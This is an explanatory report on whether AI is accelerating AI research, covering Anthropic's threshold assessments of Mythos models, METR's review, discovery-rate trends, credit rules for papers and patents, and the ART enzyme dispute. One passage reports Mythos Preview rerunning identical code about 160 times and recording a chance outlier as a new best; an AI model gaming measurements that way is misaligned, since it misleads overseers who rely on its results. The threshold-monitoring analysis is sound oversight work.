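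Anthropic summarises such changes as a slope ratio. It splits the history at one model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 with the split at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 with the split at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview.

A single jump would produce this kind of spread. If the model at the split was exactly on the old trend, a jump of 5.8 points gives the following ratios:

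| Time from the split to the jump | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 29 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 19 | 1.4 |

The 4.3 figure is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's research was running four times as fast. We can't distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration until later models come out.

### Three possible causes

A larger training run could explain a jump of this size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, 5.8 points correspond to e^(5.8/6.5), or about 2.4, times as much compute as the old trend implied. Mythos was a new tier of model above Opus, and some outside commentators suspected that its size caused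 the jump. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, but none concerns the size of the training run.

The benchmarks could also have exaggerated the jump. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped measure its score precisely. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and another reasonable choice could make the model look stronger or weaker. When the company varied the data and the method, the bend in the trend remained, but its size changed a lot.

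Anthropic credited a human breakthrough because the people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. This evidence covers only the gains Anthropic could identify, but it is the only one of the four reasons that directly concerns who made the improvement.

Another reason is that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Even if those models had caused the jump, that would not show that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. This matters for deciding whether Mythos Preview has crossed a risk threshold, but not for deciding who deserves credit for the jump. Anthropic also estimated that the productivity gains its staff reported would make overall progress less than twice as fast.

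The remaining reason is that early claims about Mythos Preview's research did not fully hold up. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the credit became less clear once Anthropic reconstructed the full timeline.

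This is useful evidence that people overestimate AI's contributions when they first see them. But Anthropic concedes that it focused on claims that AI had contributed, which biases the result. If it had examined ideas credited to people just as closely, it might have found some that came out of a conversation with Claude.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can repeat the slope calculation with public benchmark scores, though not with Anthropic's internal ones. This lets them check whether Mythos Preview stood above the trend. To find out why, they would need the size of the training run, a dated record of how the main advance came about, and the researchers' conversations with the models they were using. Anthropic shared some additional detail about the advance with external reviewers but not with the public.

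The system card also describes a rediscovery test that an outside partner ran on an unpublished machine learning task. Mythos Preview found four of the task's five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, implement and test those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

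This result is compatible with Anthropic's account of the jump, because a model may be able to find such insights without having found the ones used in its own training. The testers also warned that the task might be unusually easy to automate, since it was well defined and gave a clear signal of success fairly quickly.

### Thresholds that depend on attribution

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the September system card defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, for instance by doubling to roughly two years of progress in one, for reasons likely related to automated research.

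Anthropic wants the threshold to detect an early feedback loop in which AI development speeds itself up. Hiring, better tools or more computing power could also trigger a threshold based only on the overall pace of progress. The company therefore uses the overall pace as a first screen. If it finds no acceleration, it considers itself reasonably sure that AI isn't causing any. This reasoning works for acceleration beyond the old trend, but it would miss cases where AI was keeping progress from slowing down.

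The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time.

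OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's example is a doubling, and someone has to decide what counts as a generation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by two months. If that step was as large as the one from o1 to o3, it took a little under half of the 20 weeks that OpenAI's example implies such a step took in 2024. But the release dates can't show whether the two steps were equally large, or how much of the later one was due to AI.

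### Anthropic's findings from April to November

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this mainly on daily experience with the model rather than on the pace of progress. In one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a faster timing by chance. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

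In May, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier, and in June it reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5, which was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold either.

By September, Anthropic had released enough later models to test whether the April jump had started a faster trend. Its index put Claude Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the earlier trend line by about the same margin as other recent Mythos models. It concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the line up once without making it steeper.

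If the slope had doubled in April, the margin should have grown by another 5.7 points in five months. That is a large difference, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the scores alone couldn't rule out a steeper trend. Anthropic's internal measures of research acceleration, many of which it redacted, showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI, though the company said these measures would be slow to reveal a very recent one.

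Other tests assessed whether a model could replace researchers. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR found Mythos 5.1 much better than Anthropic's other recent models on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but below expert level at open-ended research. METR also thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like the speedrun.

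On 22 September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, METR published its independent assessment. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

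The evidence included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, while the unreleased ones make the whole trend look steeper. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone who saw only the released models could reasonably have reached Anthropic's September conclusion.

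Even a 1.9-fold acceleration doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. If AI caused more than half of the acceleration, then AI by itself accounts for a pace of at least

1 + 0.5 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.45

times the old one, and at most 1.9 times. The central estimate therefore falls short of an AI-attributable doubling, whatever AI's exact share. At the upper end of METR's interval, where the pace is 2.8 times the old one, AI would have doubled it alone if it caused at least 56% of the acceleration. If an overall doubling is enough, provided that AI is the likely main cause, 1.9 is close enough to be a matter of judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

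AI's share is also hard to check. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that describing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. The day before the announcement, the company had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible,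 but the filing is partly a forecast, so it doesn't show that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

### Discovery rates outside the laboratories

Counting public discoveries avoids the problem of redacted evidence, because anyone can do it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes in the slope of trends in software security, mathematics and optimisation, and treats January 2026 as a likely time for AI's effects to appear. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

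Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. The table shows the number disclosed in cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products.

| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 to date | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

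Flaws credited to AI account for only part of the rise. Apart from the 15 credited to AI, cURL had 21 flaws in less than six months, more than twice the total for 2025. People may have found many of those with AI and not mentioned it, or they may have searched harder. Such credits leave almost all of Microsoft's increase unexplained.

The additional flaws may also matter less. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the number disclosed, though this may be partly because exploitation often comes later.

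METR finds that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but the acceleration is poorly measured. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better test because mathematicians fixed the targets in advance. AI helped resolve three listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable and a human mathematician refuted in three or more dimensions. Three is too few to establish a new rate. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows an acceleration, but the dates are unreliable and the rate had already risen in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain.

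METR examined seven records of progress in optimisation and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model in only one change to its main version, which made it 0.6% faster. The NanoGPT speedrun has five contributions attributed to AI, which account for a fairly small share of its progress. That progress did speed up after September 2025, following eight slow months, and METR considers it conceivable that contestants were using AI without saying so.

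This surprised METR, because AI systems had beaten individual optimisation records cheaply. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws with AI, and perhaps also by older methods because they fear AI attackers. Language models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others. In some fields, the data may be too poor to show an acceleration.

Laboratories may also keep their discoveries secret. Secrecy would affect optimisation most, because a better training method is valuable to the company that finds it, while a security flaw usually has to be disclosed so that users will install the fix. Anthropic has limited how much its public models help with frontier AI development, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than the company's own staff. The flat public records are therefore weak evidence about progress inside Anthropic or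 OpenAI, though they are good evidence about the public contests.

### A large AI share with little acceleration

Even if the laboratories disclosed everything, AI's share of discoveries would not determine how much progress was speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback loop in economic terms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, only if

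return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. With capability defined as e raised to the Epoch index, the effect of algorithms on capability is 6.5, the same slope as for training compute. The remaining term, the effect of capability on research productivity, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

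To estimate the actual figure, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They divide it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

This is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

The same numbers show how AI could be responsible for much of the progress without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. The strength of the loop is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. One unit of progress by people makes AI better and so leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to another 0.32, and so on. If the elasticities stay constant and training compute doesn't grow, the total approaches

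1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 units

Progress would speed up to 2.3 times its rate without the loop, then stay at that rate. Removing AI's help would cut progress by 56%. A company in this position could cross a threshold set at double the rate of progress and still be far from runaway improvement.

AI's share could be even larger, and the acceleration smaller, if AI improves only part of the system. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use one unit of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. A second tenfold improvement to the same part reduces the total only to 1.01, a further gain of 9%. AI deserves all the credit for both improvements, but progress nearly stops after the first. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

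Progress can also stall if the AI's methods depend on scale and the company can't yet afford larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could improve narrow capabilities faster than broad ones, so a benchmark index weighted towards narrow tasks could exaggerate the overall acceleration.

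Their conclusion that the loop is currently too weak depends heavily on the return to research. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's central estimate, and research effort still grows threefold, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The requirement then falls from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the estimated 9%. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

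The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each additional point to be rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and concludes that a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such a loop. To find out which is happening, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced.

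## Naming AI contributions in papers, records and patents

Even if AI companies published the share of their advances that AI produced, people would still need to know who did what. If a new optimizer makes an expensive training run fail, the engineers need to find someone who understands it and will take responsibility for it. Knowing that AI gets 41% of the credit for the optimizer doesn't help them do that. Names on papers and patents also affect who gets promoted and who owns an invention, and they let later readers trace an idea to its source.

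An author list shows who is responsible for a paper and records who contributed to it, and these purposes can conflict. If an AI had the main idea, leaving it off the list keeps responsibility with people but makes the history less accurate. Journals try to avoid this by separating authorship from the disclosure of AI use.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, so even an agent that supplied every idea in a paper would not qualify.

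The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, gave the same reason in 2023. It added that an AI is not a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

This could let people put their names to an AI's ideas, so both bodies require disclosure. COPE wants authors to state in the methods section which tool they used and how. ICMJE wants a description of the AI use in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper, and warns that journals may treat non-disclosure as misconduct. In January 2026 it added a section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which extends the duty to disclose to reviewers and editors.

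A truthful disclosure can still be uninformative. "We used Claude for data analysis" identifies the tool and its purpose, but not whether Claude suggested the paper's main hypothesis or only ran a test that the authors specified. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), similarly notes that it may be hard to distinguish an AI draft that a person edited from a person's draft that an AI edited. Assigning credit for an idea that developed over a long conversation with an AI is no easier.

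Two research letters, summarised in Awesome Capital's blog post *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), found that only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to medical journals disclosed using AI, which is probably well below actual use. At the JAMA Network journals, the most common declared use was correcting or polishing language (68%).

### Why a US patent needs a human inventor

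Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for two US patents that named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they made with an AI's help.

In February 2024, the US Patent Office issued guidance that allowed patents on inventions made with AI if a person had contributed significantly. The office judged this contribution with a test that courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. It withdrew the guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception, under which a person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The joint-inventor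 test applies only when more than one person was involved.

Calling the AI a tool simplifies the paperwork, but if the AI conceived the invention, there is still no person who qualifies as the inventor. A company therefore has a reason to emphasise its scientists' ideas in a patent application, even though it has a commercial reason to emphasise the AI's independence in a press release about the same work.

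### Three ways to record the AI's part

Many journals use CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles that includes conceptualization, methodology, software, investigation, validation and supervision. Authors can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. The list was designed for people, but a research team could use the same roles in its own records to describe what an AI agent contributed.

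Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, went further and required an AI as first author. Authors also completed a checklist grading how much AI had contributed to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. The grades were A (people did at least 95% of the work), B (mostly people), C (mostly AI) and D (AI did more than 95%). This makes papers easy to compare, but authors grade themselves, and the grades don't show which ideas came from the AI.

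Mathematicians label AI contributions to individual results. Terence Tao maintains a public page on AI contributions to Paul Erdős's problems, which separates solutions that an AI produced largely alone from joint work with people and from cases where the AI found an existing solution in the literature. In October 2025, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that a website had listed as open only because its maintainer didn't know of those papers, and an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Tao's page can also be updated when someone finds an earlier proof, which an author list can't record. Such labels work best when people have agreed beforehand on what counts as a solution, and training improvements have no comparable list of agreed targets.

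### One improvement, recorded with CRediT

Suppose Ana, a researcher, asks an agent to reduce the computation needed to train a small model. She writes the scoring rule but suggests no method. The agent tests 60 changes and finds that making smaller updates to one layer late in training saves 8% of the computation. Ben, a colleague, repeats the comparison with new random seeds and ten times as much computation, and finds that the change saves 5%.

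| CRediT role | Ana | Agent | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Supporting: set the goal | Lead: had the idea | |
| Methodology | Supporting: wrote the scoring rule | Lead: designed the experiments | Supporting: designed the larger test |
| Software and investigation | | Lead | Supporting: ran the larger test |
| Validation | | | Lead |
| Supervision | Lead | | |

The notes after the colons matter more than the grades. CRediT defines conceptualization to include both research goals and ideas, so without the notes, the top row would look the same whether Ana had set a goal or suggested a vague version of the change. The record should also link to the session where the change first appeared, so readers can check the agent's "lead" grade.

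In a journal that follows the ICMJE's authorship criteria, Ana and Ben could be the authors if they also wrote and approved the paper and took responsibility for it. They would describe the agent's work in the methods section.

A US patent would be harder to get, because Ana had a goal but no solution and Ben only tested an existing one, and neither normally counts as conception. If Ben had found that the change failed in larger models and worked out a modification that made it work there, he would have a much stronger claim to have invented the modified version. *Thaler v. Vidal* doesn't settle such cases, because Thaler insisted that no person was the inventor.

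### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

In September 2026, a dispute about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, showed how much can depend on such records. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system built around one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. In the system, which Anthropic named ART, the enzyme's gene is next to a second gene of unknown function and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

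Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search an enormous DNA database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed the repeats, measured their spacing, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

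Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report as describing a search "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which the report's authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats are copied into short RNAs during infection, but did not determine what the system does or whether the enzyme is active. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

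The technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* credits AI agents with the discovery in its title, but the six named authors, who take responsibility for the work, are all people.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team called the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the giant viruses that carry them, and had known of the repeats for more than a year but had not published. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre calls Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding".

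Mestre had also used Claude heavily in this research and given it drafts of his dissertation. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), extensions gave Claude access to parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks his material may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have supplied more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second more plausible, and points out that the prompt was narrow and that experts had already prepared the data.

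Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The dispute is over who recognised the repeats and the partner gene as parts of one system. Neither side discovered the enzyme. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper that had described one in a giant virus, along with the non-coding DNA beside it.

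### Which records would settle it

Mestre could have been first even if Claude found the system independently. Dated drafts, analysis files and messages would show what his group knew and when. Google's version history would be especially useful, because Google isn't a party to the dispute. An independent biologist could privately compare these files with Anthropic's report. This could settle who was first, but not whether Claude had learned of the system from Mestre.

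For that, an outside auditor would have to search the model's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and for "jumbotron" in text about viruses. The auditor could also ask the same version of the model what a jumbotron is in a virus. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, since the group had not published the name, but a wrong answer would do little to rule one out, as with any memory check.

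Some evidence supports Anthropic. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They trace this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If the signals respond to repeats in general, Claude didn't need Mestre's drafts to notice these repeats. But noticing them is only part of the finding, and something Claude learned in training could still have made them seem worth reporting.

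Anthropic could help check for a leak by giving the same data and prompt to a capable model from a company whose products Mestre's group had never used. If that model also reported ART, a leak would no longer be needed to explain Claude's result. If it didn't, that wouldn't establish a leak, because the model might just be worse at biology than Claude.

Checking Mestre's preferred explanation requires different records: the full prompt, any earlier prompts and abandoned searches, how people prepared the database, and the messages where they decided what to follow up. Earlier searches matter because a team that tried ten prompts and reported the best one would have done some of the choosing itself. Press accounts quote only a few words of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* linked to the complete starting prompt for an earlier project.

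Experts can write a good prompt and then leave the agents alone, so the human authors' expertise is not evidence that they directed the agents without disclosing it. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The dispute was still open in mid-October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

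### Improvements that nobody publishes

Mestre could object because Anthropic published its result and he recognised it. If an AI company finds a better training method and keeps it secret, nobody outside the company can recognise their own idea in it. Researchers at many companies discuss unpublished work with the same few AI models, so a similar overlap could happen in AI research without anyone noticing.

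Journals and patent offices would not ask about AI contributions that a company keeps secret, because disclosure rules apply only when authors submit a paper and inventorship rules only when someone applies for a patent. Secrecy is also the obvious choice for an improvement that no person conceived, since a patent may be unavailable and applying for one would normally reveal the method to competitors.

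Contributor lists also suit a single finished project better than a new model, which may combine dozens of changes. They leave out the ideas a researcher rejected, although choosing what not to run can save more computation than any one improvement. Because they don't show how much each change improved the model, an AI that led ten trivial changes could look more important than a person who led the one important change.

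A company could keep a better record by making an entry whenever it adopts a change to its training recipe. The entry would name who set the problem, link to the message or agent session where the idea first appeared, list who tested and approved it, and give the measured saving. Anthropic already attributes progress to specific staff, but attributions made months later depend on what people remember of their conversations with Claude. Outside evaluators could check entries against the sessions without publishing the methods.
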